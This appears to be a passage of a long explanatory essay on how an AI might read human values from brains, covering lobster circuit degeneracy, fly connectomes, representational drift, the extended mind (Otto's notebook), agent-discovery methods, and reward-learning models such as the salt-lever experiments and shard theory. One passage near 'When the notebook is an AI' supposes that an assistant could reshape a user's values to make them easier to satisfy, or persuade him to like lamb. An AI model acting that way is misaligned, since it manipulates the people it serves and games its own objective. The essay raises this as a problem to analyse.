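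This conflicts less with the slot-machine results than it seems to, because people may do both. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, participants chose more variably but learned more precisely when there was more unexpected change. A single source of noise could hardly explain both changes. The mix probably depends on the task, so an AI couldn't measure it once in a laboratory and apply the result to Mara's bread.

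Imprecise learning may even be useful. Findling and Wyart (2024), in *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, found that moderate noise inside artificial neural networks helped them cope with kinds of uncertainty absent from their training. So even if we know where the noise is, we may not know whether to treat it as a fault.

### Twenty million lobster stomachs

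Two brains can also do the same thing with differently built circuits, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. The best-known demonstration comes from a small group of nerve cells in the lobster's stomach, where three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order. This pattern, called the pyloric rhythm, drives the stomach muscles.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a computer model with one cell of each type and seven connections between them. They gave each connection five or six possible strengths, from nothing to strong enough to control the receiving cell completely, and used five or six versions of each cell. They then simulated every combination:

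| Circuits | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period, within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The successful circuits had little in common. Every combination of cell versions appeared among them, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum, while the seventh had to be weak. Even among the 633 circuits that agreed with one chosen circuit to within 10 percent on all 15 features, most connection strengths still covered the whole range.

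Living lobsters might vary less than the simulated circuits, but Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the electrical properties of the same identified cell differed severalfold between animals. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result from a different method of searching for circuits, with seven of the model's 15 parameters spanning more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

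This kind of variety doesn't stop the AI from reading values correctly. If the algorithm is "burst in this order, with this timing", then all 452,516 circuits run it. Likewise, if Mara's brain and her neighbour's computed the same utilities with different connection strengths, the two people would have the same values. The AI would have to work out a separate implementation mapping for each brain, which is a lot of work but doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

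The circuits may differ even if their rhythms are alike. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that a disturbance can reveal differences between circuits that seem identical, for example when a pulse of current shifts the timing of one circuit's rhythm more than another's. By Chalmers's strong conditionals, two circuits that respond differently to the pulse run different algorithms if the description covers such pulses, and the same algorithm if it leaves them out. The same may be true of two people who have agreed on everything so far but would disagree under a stress neither has faced.

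### How much does a wiring diagram fix?

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used artificial networks to test whether a complete connectome is enough to determine what a brain does. One network, the teacher, stood for a real brain. Another, the student, had the same connections but unknown properties in its individual cells, and learned to reproduce the teacher's activity. The connections alone often did not determine the activity, because networks with the same connections but different cell properties could behave differently. But when the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it often predicted the activity of the rest correctly too.

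So one wiring diagram fits many algorithms. This problem differs from Mara's gate because a wiring diagram describes a brain incompletely, and each setting of the cells is a different possible brain. More data can narrow the possibilities, whereas for Mara's gate we already know everything about the voltages.

Identifying a circuit's mechanism also requires knowing its wiring, because a network fitted to recordings from a small share of the cells can match their activity well and still work by a different mechanism. Networks of the usual kind are also poor at predicting what happens when an experimenter switches cells on or off.

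Researchers have come closest to simulating a whole brain in the fruit fly. Xu (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that a consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024, and that the first complete connectome of a male's central nervous system followed in September 2026. Knowing what a circuit is for makes up for some of what a connectome omits. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model with connections copied from the fly's visual system and its remaining settings adjusted until it could detect motion. The model then predicted how individual neurons respond to moving images. This shortcut would be circular for Mara, because the AI is trying to find out what her circuits are for.

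Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, asked what the wiring does without any such adjustment. They built a network of 172,433 simple model neurons from the connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, gave every neuron the same published settings, and connected the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules. The simulated fly navigated around walls to reach 95 percent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled which neurons connect to which but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, it reached 18 percent.

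Only seven of 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour passed outright. One escape pathway failed because in real flies it depends partly on a direct electrical contact between cells, which the connectome does not record. With identical wiring, a neuron that steers a walking fly turned the model away from the correct side when the rest of the network was silent, and towards it when there was background activity.

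The model also shows that a reading of values can depend on a rule the modellers wrote. Some output neurons in the mushroom body, a region of the fly's brain, drive the fly towards an odour and others drive it away. Minnick and colleagues treated the balance between them as the fly's attraction to the odour and used it to steer the body. After a simulated punishment weakened some of the connections, the balance changed sign, and none of 20 flies reached the odour. When they used the neurons' total activity instead, all 20 still went to the odour after the same punishment. In a living fly, the cells that receive these neurons' signals determine which quantity matters, and biologists have good evidence that it is the balance. To read values from a human brain, an AI would first have to find the corresponding cells.

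A model's realistic behaviour is weak evidence that it works like the animal. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, used a tiny worm's connectome to control a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The translating network was responsible for the walking, much as the flexible maps were responsible for the results in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues.

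The same caution applies to the videos that spread in September 2026, in which fly connectomes seemed to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations did not run the full loop from senses to movement. The maker of one said that it had learned a single track and barely used its visual input. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many as Minnick and colleagues' network, and nobody has a connectome of a whole human brain.

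### When the cells change

Even a perfect mapping for a single brain may go out of date. In mice, the cells that respond to a particular place or smell can change over days and weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift.

Some drift in neural activity doesn't require a new mapping. Suppose the sum of two cells' activity represents how much Mara cares about her neighbour's meals. If the first cell goes from 3 to 1 and the second from 1 to 3, the sum is still 4. But if a third cell takes over from the first, the old mapping gives the wrong number, and the AI has to fit a new one.

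Drift is also a case of many circuits for one algorithm, with one circuit replacing another in the same brain, so it does no harm as long as the algorithm stays the same. But if the AI assumes that Mara's values haven't changed and chooses each month's mapping to keep them constant, it will mistake a real change for drift. It needs some points of comparison that don't depend on the mapping, such as how she responds to the same few situations each month, though those responses may change for reasons other than a change in her values.

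### Octopuses and corkscrews

Philosophers have argued about interchangeable mechanisms since the 1960s, under the name of multiple realizability. Putnam used the argument against the theory that each mental state is identical to a type of brain state. If pain were a particular physical and chemical state, every creature that can feel pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, would have to be capable of that state. Putnam thought this very unlikely because their nervous systems evolved so differently. Even one mental state with different physical bases in two species would refute the theory. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to inputs, behaviour and other states. Any attempt to read values from an algorithm relies on a similar idea.

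Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), reply that a physical difference is not enough for multiple realization. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull a cork in the same way, so they are not two ways of being a corkscrew. Multiple realization requires two things that do the same job in relevantly different ways, and the difference must go beyond the ordinary variation among things of one kind. Polger and Shapiro think that few of the familiar examples meet these conditions, and that identity theories are more defensible than most philosophers suppose.

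The lobster circuits would probably fail their test. The differences in connection strength affect the rhythm, but they look like variation within one design, in which cells inhibit one another and fire when the inhibition ends.

This dispute matters little to an AI extracting values, because neither view implies that one brain has two sets of values. If Polger and Shapiro are right, human brains may be similar enough that a mapping worked out for one person is a good starting point for the next. If Putnam is right, the AI may have to work out a new mapping for an octopus.

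### Which measurements would narrow the choice

For Mara's bakeries, the most useful data would come from giving her the same choice more than once, varying how many more times she will have it, and checking whether her odd choices come in runs. With recordings from inside her brain, an AI could also see whether the variation arises before or after she compares the options. To tell apart candidates that share a wiring diagram, it would need recordings from some of the neurons, the properties of the cells, and the results of switching some of them on or off. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes combining wiring with a few recordings as a way to determine which activity a network produces. The AI would need to repeat these measurements over months to account for drift.

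Most of this is possible in flies and some of it in mice. In people, researchers can repeat choices and record from a few cells during surgery, but they can't set thousands of neurons to chosen values. Many candidates will therefore remain possible for human brains for a long time, even where a better experiment would eliminate them.

More data of this kind would not help with Mara's medium voltages or the deluded pond animal, where the rival readings already give the same value for every voltage.

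## Where does the deciding system end?

Even if we could record perfectly, we would still have to choose which parts of the world to record. A decision algorithm takes inputs and returns choices, so anyone who attributes one to a brain has to draw a line between the algorithm and its inputs. That line could be at the eyes, deeper in the brain, or outside the body, and moving it can change the values an AI finds.

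On the natural reading of the pond animal, the taste cell represents a credence and the drive cell represents an expected utility. Whether the animal's algorithm includes either depends on where the deciding system's boundary is drawn.

| Where the line runs | Input | What remains inside |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensors | sugar and bitterness, on or off | credences, utilities and a choice |
| After the taste cell | a ready-made credence | utilities and a choice |
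| After the drive cell | a ready-made expected utility | "approach if above 0" |

If we draw the line after the drive cell, the animal still runs an algorithm and every strong conditional still holds, but the algorithm contains no values. Extending the line to enclose the whole pond and everything that affects it causes a different problem, because the system then has no input, and any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

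### Paralysis and hunger

Chalmers moves the system's boundary inward to answer an objection. Someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed seems to have no inputs or outputs, yet may well have a mind. Chalmers replies that even if the person's visual cortex receives no signals now, their internal state would change in complex ways if it did. The conditionals therefore hold if we count stimulation of the optic nerve or the cortex as the input, and we can treat outputs similarly.

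Suppose Mara has an accident of this kind. If an AI kept the line at her skin, it would find that her policy is to do nothing, whatever happens, and would learn nothing about what she wants. If it moved the line to her visual and motor cortex, all the cells that weigh her neighbour's interests against her own would still be inside. The AI can safely move the line inward as long as it stops before those cells, but to find them it already needs a rough idea of the algorithm.

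Signals from the rest of the body are harder to classify as inside or outside the deciding system, because they affect how much a person wants something. Alison Wren and colleagues reported in 2001 that nine healthy volunteers ate 28 percent more at a buffet during an infusion of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases, than during an infusion of salt water. In mice, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues found in 2020 that signals from the gut create a preference for sugar that doesn't depend on tasting it.

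If ghrelin is part of Mara's algorithm, an infusion before lunch makes her value food more, and a helper should offer her more food. If ghrelin is an input to the algorithm, the infusion is a false signal that her stomach is empty, and a helper should correct it. We could avoid the choice by attributing to her a fixed utility function in which a sandwich is worth 3 when ghrelin is high and 1 when it is low, but we could then treat any influence on anybody the same way. A religious convert's new convictions would be one more input to a function the convert had all along, and nobody's values could change.

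### Otto gives up meat

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a person's thinking can extend outside the body. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. If an implant in the brain did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Under what philosophers call the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if we would count it as such had it happened inside the head.

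Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers think that Otto likewise believed it before he looked it up.

The Otto example also applies to values. After visiting a slaughterhouse, Otto writes "no more meat" in his notebook. He soon forgets the visit and the decision, but he checks the notebook before every meal and orders vegetables. One day his nephew, who thinks Otto needs to gain weight, tears out the page. At lunch Otto orders lamb and enjoys it.

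| | Notebook inside the line | Notebook outside the line |
|---|---|---|
| What the nephew removed | one of Otto's values | evidence of what Otto had decided |
| What Otto wants now | lamb | to keep a resolution he can't remember |
| What a helper would do | order the lamb | tell him about the resolution |

If the notebook is part of Otto, the nephew has done something like brain surgery. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. But counting the notebook as part of Otto also makes the damage harder to repair on his behalf, because his present values include no objection to lamb. If the notebook is outside Otto, he has lost only evidence, and an AI has the same reason to inform him as it has to tell Fred which box holds the diamond. This second reading works only if Otto's brain still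 contains something that makes the evidence matter to him, such as a wish to keep his resolutions or a concern for animals.

Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts from a causal model of each adult's brain, so it puts Otto's notebook outside the deciding system. It would attribute the same values to two Ottos with identical brains, even if one notebook contained "no more meat" and the other a list of favourite steakhouses.

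Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically endorses it when he reads it, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. The last feature would exclude an entry his nephew forged about how much Otto loves lamb, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether that feature is necessary, and they leave open whether Otto believes what someone else has inserted. None of the four helps with a missing page, because there is no entry to check. Ku's weight for agential identity might help if the notebook counted as part of the deciding system, since it discounts changes in value that a person's own standards did not bring about.

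### Coupled to a mind, or part of it?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer they attribute to Clark is that it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that the extended mind thesis confuses coupling with constitution. On their view, a notebook can affect Otto's thinking all day without being part of it, and whether something thinks depends on the kind of processes inside it.

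Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), points out that a single neuron in a monkey's brain doesn't think either, however well connected it is. The relevant question is whether the neuron or the notebook is part of a larger system that thinks. This answers the joke, but we still need a reason to include the notebook in the larger system. According to Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017), Adams and Aizawa accept that extended thinking is logically possible and deny only that it happens in our world. If so, the dispute depends on what notebooks and memories actually do.

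Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) points to differences between human memory and notebooks. For example, people remember a pair of words better if they make up their own link between the two, while a notebook keeps any pair equally well. Rupert holds that thinking depends heavily on tools but does not contain them. Rowlands replies that critics misread the parity principle as requiring external processes to resemble internal ones. According to Kirchhoff's *Extended cognition and constitution*, arguments that rely on equal function either let far too much into the mind or get stuck on how finely to describe the function. Notebooks and memories both store and return information but differ in finer detail, so where the system ends depends partly on the level of description.

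*Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* objects that ordinary beliefs, unlike external records, respond to changes in a person's other beliefs. This matters more for values than for addresses, because a utility function has to rank options against one another, and separate notes don't do that. Suppose page 12 of Otto's notebook contains "no more meat" and page 40 contains "Sunday treat: beef broth". Inga, having given up meat, would probably hesitate over the broth as soon as she thought of it. Otto's entries can contradict each other until he happens to read both.

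Rupert later proposed a positive criterion, that a person's cognitive system is the lasting set of mechanisms that work together, in varying combinations, across many tasks. Otto's notebook does better on this test than the pencil, because he uses it in museums, restaurants and shops. But most of the mechanisms that work together in Otto keep working when he doesn't have the notebook, such as when he showers. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins instead draws the boundary where the density of interaction drops steeply. He concludes that a ship's crew and its instruments can form a single cognitive system, so an AI that used his criterion might look for the values of the crew and instruments as a whole.

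### Markov blankets

Statistics offers a more exact way to draw a line. In a causal model without loops, the Markov blanket of a group of variables consists of the outside variables that directly affect the group, those the group directly affects, and any others that directly affect the latter. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the group from the rest of the world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used such blankets to define the boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

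In the pond animal, the blanket of the taste cell and drive cell together consists of the two sensors and the movement, which looks like a sensible boundary. But the drive cell alone also has a blanket, consisting of the taste cell and the movement. Any other group of variables has one too, including Otto with his notebook, or Otto with his notebook and his waiter. The definition gives a group's boundary once someone has chosen the group.

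Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a broader criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish Pearl blankets, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model that shows which variables a calculation can ignore, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist without further philosophical assumptions. Adding a variable to a model can also move its Pearl blanket. If we add the nerves between the pond animal's sensors and its taste cell, the nerves replace the sensors in the blanket, although the animal hasn't changed.

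### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose finding agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

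In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Given time to learn, the mouse switches to going left if an experimenter starts putting the cheese there most of the time, or if it starts slipping three times out of four.

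The same method can separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals if agents always respond optimally and experimenters can change every relevant part of the situation in a way the agent can learn about. People often don't respond optimally, and nobody could change every relevant part of a person's life in that way.

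The pond animal fails the test because it never learns. A thermostat also fails, because it would keep switching on its heater even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, since designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

Otto's notebook has a surprisingly good claim to be part of the deciding system. Suppose Otto refuses lamb, and his restaurant starts making it out of soya. He hears about this, writes it down, and orders the lamb the following week. Without the notebook, he would have forgotten and kept refusing. His brain can adapt on its own over a single lunch, but over a week it needs the notebook. So where the deciding system ends depends on how much time we allow for learning.

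The result also depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. If a model included Otto's meals but not the animals, the procedure would likewise label vegetables as something he wants for their own sake.

A more troubling failure occurs when a person and a robot share the same goal, as in a standard model of a helpful machine. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it. Until they do, the procedure can't distinguish a person from a perfectly faithful helper.

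### Does the shortest description settle it?

Clark and Chalmers argue partly from simplicity. We can explain Otto's walk by saying that he wants to see the exhibition and believes the museum is on 53rd Street. If the notebook is outside his mind, we have to add that he believes the address is in the notebook, and that the notebook contains "53rd Street". They think repeating this in every explanation of what he does is pointlessly complex.

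In a complete description, the rule "look it up first" appears only once. Suppose Otto reads "no more meat" in his notebook before each of 50 meals. The shortest description of his inputs contains the phrase once, which takes 96 bits (12 characters at eight bits each), with an instruction to repeat it. A plain list would contain the phrase 50 times and take 4,800 bits, which would seem to favour putting the notebook inside the system. With the shortest description, the two boundaries differ only by the length of the repeat instruction, perhaps a few dozen bits, and a different programming language could reverse so small a gap.

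This comparison requires both descriptions to cover the same things, namely Otto, his notebook and his meals. If an AI had to describe only what lies inside the line, it could get the shortest description by drawing the line around nothing. If it got credit for everything it explained, as Ku's preference for ambitious algorithms might suggest, the line would expand. It could take in the restaurant's kitchen, for example, because the restaurant serves the same dishes every Friday and including the kitchen would also shorten the description.

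Kenton and colleagues find other problems with defining agents by compression, as Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice has a policy too short to compress. The definition also depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe could count as an agent. Description length is a way to compare algorithms within a boundary, but someone has to choose the boundary first.

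### When the notebook is an AI

Otto's notebook changes only when someone writes in it, but chatbots adapt to the people who use them. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that generative AI can become part of them.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) replies that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". Otto doesn't check his notebook for errors, but people should check what a language model tells them, so careful use doesn't meet the condition of automatic endorsement. Awkwardly, this means that the less critically someone uses a chatbot, the stronger the case that it is part of their mind. The paper prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic endorsement. It warns that people may lose the abilities they hand over, or that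 the extender may manipulate them.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) sets three other conditions: the person and the AI adapt to each other, the AI performs the same function as the mental process, and the two are causally coupled. Anyone who denies that such an AI is part of the person must reject functionalism or say what is missing. The missing element might be the way a person's beliefs adjust to one another, though a chatbot that remembers everything its user tells it could come closer to this than a notebook. *The Library Theorem* (2026), which discusses language models that look things up in files, adds that the files extend the system only if it consults them and treats them as authoritative.

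The point at which an AI gets involved matters most for values. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) discusses AI that takes part while a person's intention is still forming. Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an assistant that suggests a dish before he has thought about lunch. He accepts the fish, and soon he wants fish on most days. An AI trying to extract his values would have to decide whether the assistant supplied input to the algorithm that produced this wish or was part of it.

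The answer also affects what companies may do to their products. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when users reason with an AI closely enough, restricting it is better understood as an intervention in their thinking. On this view, a software update to Otto's assistant could resemble what his nephew did to the notebook. Even if the AI only supports a user's thinking, disrupting it must be justified in proportion to what the user loses. The companies that impose the restrictions also decide whether this principle applies.

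The problem becomes circular if the assistant is also the AI that extracts Otto's values. If the deciding system includes the assistant, the assistant could change Otto's values by changing itself, and choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Kosoy's protocol avoids this by taking values only from agents that acted before the AI existed. Limiting the system to Otto's brain would prevent the assistant from changing his values directly, but it could still persuade him to like lamb.

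## Do the values lie in the present policy or in the learning process behind it?

If an assistant persuades Otto to like lamb, it changes his brain through ordinary learning. Even if everyone agrees that the system that makes his decisions lies entirely inside his skull, his values could be the ones he had before, the ones he has now, or something that stayed the same throughout. All brains keep learning, so an AI would have to choose among these for anyone.

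Suppose Mara smokes and wishes she didn't. At least four things could count as her values:

- Her current policy, which is to light a cigarette after lunch and whenever she is anxious.
- The learned estimates behind the policy, meaning how good her brain has come to expect smoking, food or praise to be.
- The reward signals that shaped those estimates, together with the rule for learning from them. Nicotine sets off such signals, and so do food and company.
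- The dispositions she would have after more learning, for example after a year without cigarettes.

A helper who went by the policy or the estimates would keep Mara supplied with cigarettes. One who went by the reward signals might offer her a nicotine drip. One who went by her later dispositions would probably help her quit, but only because the example assumes a year without cigarettes. After another year of smoking, she might want them more.

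### Learning from one taste

Most accounts of how brains learn values rely on the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the simplest version,

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a metal lever slides into a rat's cage, and a few seconds later the rat gets a mouthful of horribly salty water, a reward of −1. The rat's estimate for the lever starts at 0, and α is 0.2. The error is −1, so the estimate falls to −0.2. The next time, the error is −0.8 and the estimate falls to −0.36. After 50 rounds the estimate is almost exactly −1 and the errors have nearly vanished, because the rat expects what it gets.

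In cached choice, an animal looks up stored estimates like this one. In model-based choice, it works out what each action would lead to. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) explains that this requires a transition function, which gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome. In its example, opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. If the bar is worth 5 and an empty shelf 0, opening the fridge is worth 4.5. If someone then goes off chocolate, a model-based chooser lowers the value of opening the fridge immediately, while a cached value of 4.5 falls only after they have opened it and been disappointed a few times.

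### Rats that sought what had disgusted them

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with levers of this kind. A tube delivered liquid straight into each rat's mouth. One lever, which had its own sound, always came before a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third had no consequence. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

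These rats had never been short of salt. One night the experimenters injected them with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate severe salt deficiency. The next day, the experimenters presented the salt lever without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. They did not taste the salt in their new state until later that day, when they reacted to it as rats do to pleasant tastes. After several days with free access to salt, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

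The update rule can't produce this result. Seeing the lever without salt raises a stored estimate of −1 only to −0.8, so the rats should still have kept away. Even if each mouthful had given a reward of +1, the estimate would have become positive only after the fourth.

Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). If we ignore later rewards, the pull of a cue is its learned value plus the natural logarithm of κ. The factor κ is 1 in the bodily state in which the animal learned, and it grows with the appetite for salt. On an ordinary day log κ is 0 and the pull is −1. If κ rises to 7.4, log κ is 2 and the pull becomes +1. This factor must be specific to salt, because the other levers became no more attractive.

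The experiment counts most clearly against looking for values in cached estimates, because the rats' stored estimate was strongly negative just before they rushed to the lever. It also counts against inferring a policy from past behaviour. Strictly, a policy covers situations that have never come up, so "approach when short of salt" was always part of the rats' policy, but nobody could have known that from watching them. A forecast of what the rats would want after more learning would also have failed if it had assumed they were well fed, and the change needed no further learning anyway.

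The remaining explanation combines a learned association between the lever and a salty taste with an innate circuit that rates the taste by what the body needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) supports the part about the circuit. When rats with normal salt levels tasted salt, their dopamine neurons, which are thought to signal reward prediction errors, became less active than usual. After salt depletion, the same taste raised their activity even more than sugar had. But the paper suggests that salt may be unique among foods in switching between punishment and reward, so the result may not extend to most of what people want.

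Rats don't always adjust so quickly. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) compares the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. In a related test, rats that had worked for food only when hungry kept pressing the food lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to reach the food.

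Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms for AI safety, proposes that innate circuits respond mainly to what the brain predicts for the next few seconds, and that for distant outcomes the brain relies on learned estimates, which are slower to adjust. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds, right before the salt, while the food lever was several steps away from a meal. If Byrnes is right, a helper who took the full rat's lever presses as a sign of what it wanted would bring it food that it would refuse.

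### Innate drives as the root of values

According to Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the brain assigns every thought a number called valence. Plans with positive valence tend to stay in mind and lead to action, while those with negative valence give way to other thoughts. An innate drive, such as a circuit that responds to pain or to eating when hungry, can set a thought's valence directly. Otherwise the brain estimates it from past cases. Since these estimates derive from earlier valences, Byrnes concludes that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives.

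But Byrnes distinguishes drives from goals. A drive is a circuit that emits a signal in certain situations, whereas a goal such as getting out of debt consists of concepts a person learned during life. A helper who knew every drive in Mara's brain would therefore still not know what she is trying to do.

Byrnes applies the theory to a smoker who wants to quit. The thought of a cigarette has positive valence, but the thought of being drawn to cigarettes has negative valence. Whether the person smokes depends on which thought comes to mind and how strong its valence is. When people talk about their values, they think about how their words will come across, so dislike of the craving influences what they say more than what they do. Byrnes is happy to define a person's values as roughly what they say when asked, though this is "mostly just an argument about definitions". By that definition, Mara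 would value not smoking, even if that value had little effect on her.

A more recent post, Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), gives a reason not to identify values with reward signals. It distinguishes learning about the world, such as finding out the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes desires. In one example, a man leading a long disarmament project turns down a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The drug would give him plenty of reward, but he would stop caring about nuclear war. His refusal makes sense only if his present desires count for something against the reward the drug would bring. Byrnes has also always avoided cigarettes in order not to become addicted, but someone who identifies values with reward signals could explain that as a forecast that illness would take away more reward than nicotine would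 bring.

### Values as what reinforcement leaves behind

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, identifies values with the products of learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions that past reinforcement formed and that particular contexts activate. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. Enough repetition creates a "shard", an influence towards friendship that becomes active in similar situations.

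On this view, Mara's urge to smoke after lunch and the worry about her lungs that she feels on the stairs are both values. Her addiction differs from her other values in its strength and in the contexts that trigger it, so a helper who wants to side with the worry needs a further reason. Her wish not to have the urge might be that reason, but the wish would be another shard.

The salt experiment is awkward for shard theory. AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast that interviewed Pope, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. Nothing good had followed the salt lever in the rats' lifetimes, so reinforcement can't have made them attracted to it. Pope and Turner could reply that salt is a special case with its own innate circuit, and that reinforcement still shapes nearly everything people would call a value.

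In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) agrees that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, Mara might read a single article about lung disease and want cigarettes less everywhere, including in places where she has always enjoyed smoking.

Learning may also change what counts as a reward. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) separates ends, which have value in themselves, from means, which matter only for what they lead to, and examines how people learn new ends. If Mara first smoked to be with her friends but now smokes alone, cigarettes may have changed from a means to an end. In that case, her reward signals also depend on her history, so an AI can't treat them as the fixed part of her.

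### Setpoints and goals

Another group of theories starts with the states that a body or a person tries to reach. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state H, such as its levels of glucose and salt, and an ideal setpoint. The reward of an outcome that changes the state by K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

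reward = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose salt is the only variable, its setpoint is 10, and the drive is the distance from that setpoint. For a rat at 10, a dose of 3 units raises the drive from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. For a rat at 4, the same dose lowers the drive from 6 to 3, so the reward is +3, and this change of sign requires no learning.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent objectives if the animal discounts the future. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at successive moments, and the animal multiplies rewards by γ for each moment of delay, its total reward comes to

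D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

When γ is below 1, the policy with the highest total reward is the one that keeps the later drives lowest. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bracketed term drops out of the formula. The total reward then depends only on the starting and final states, so a dangerous detour would not lower it.

The result means that an AI needn't decide whether the rat wants reward or stability, because both lead to the same choices. For the same reason, the rat's choices alone can't show which one it wants, and the difference would matter to a helper who could supply reward signals without the salt.

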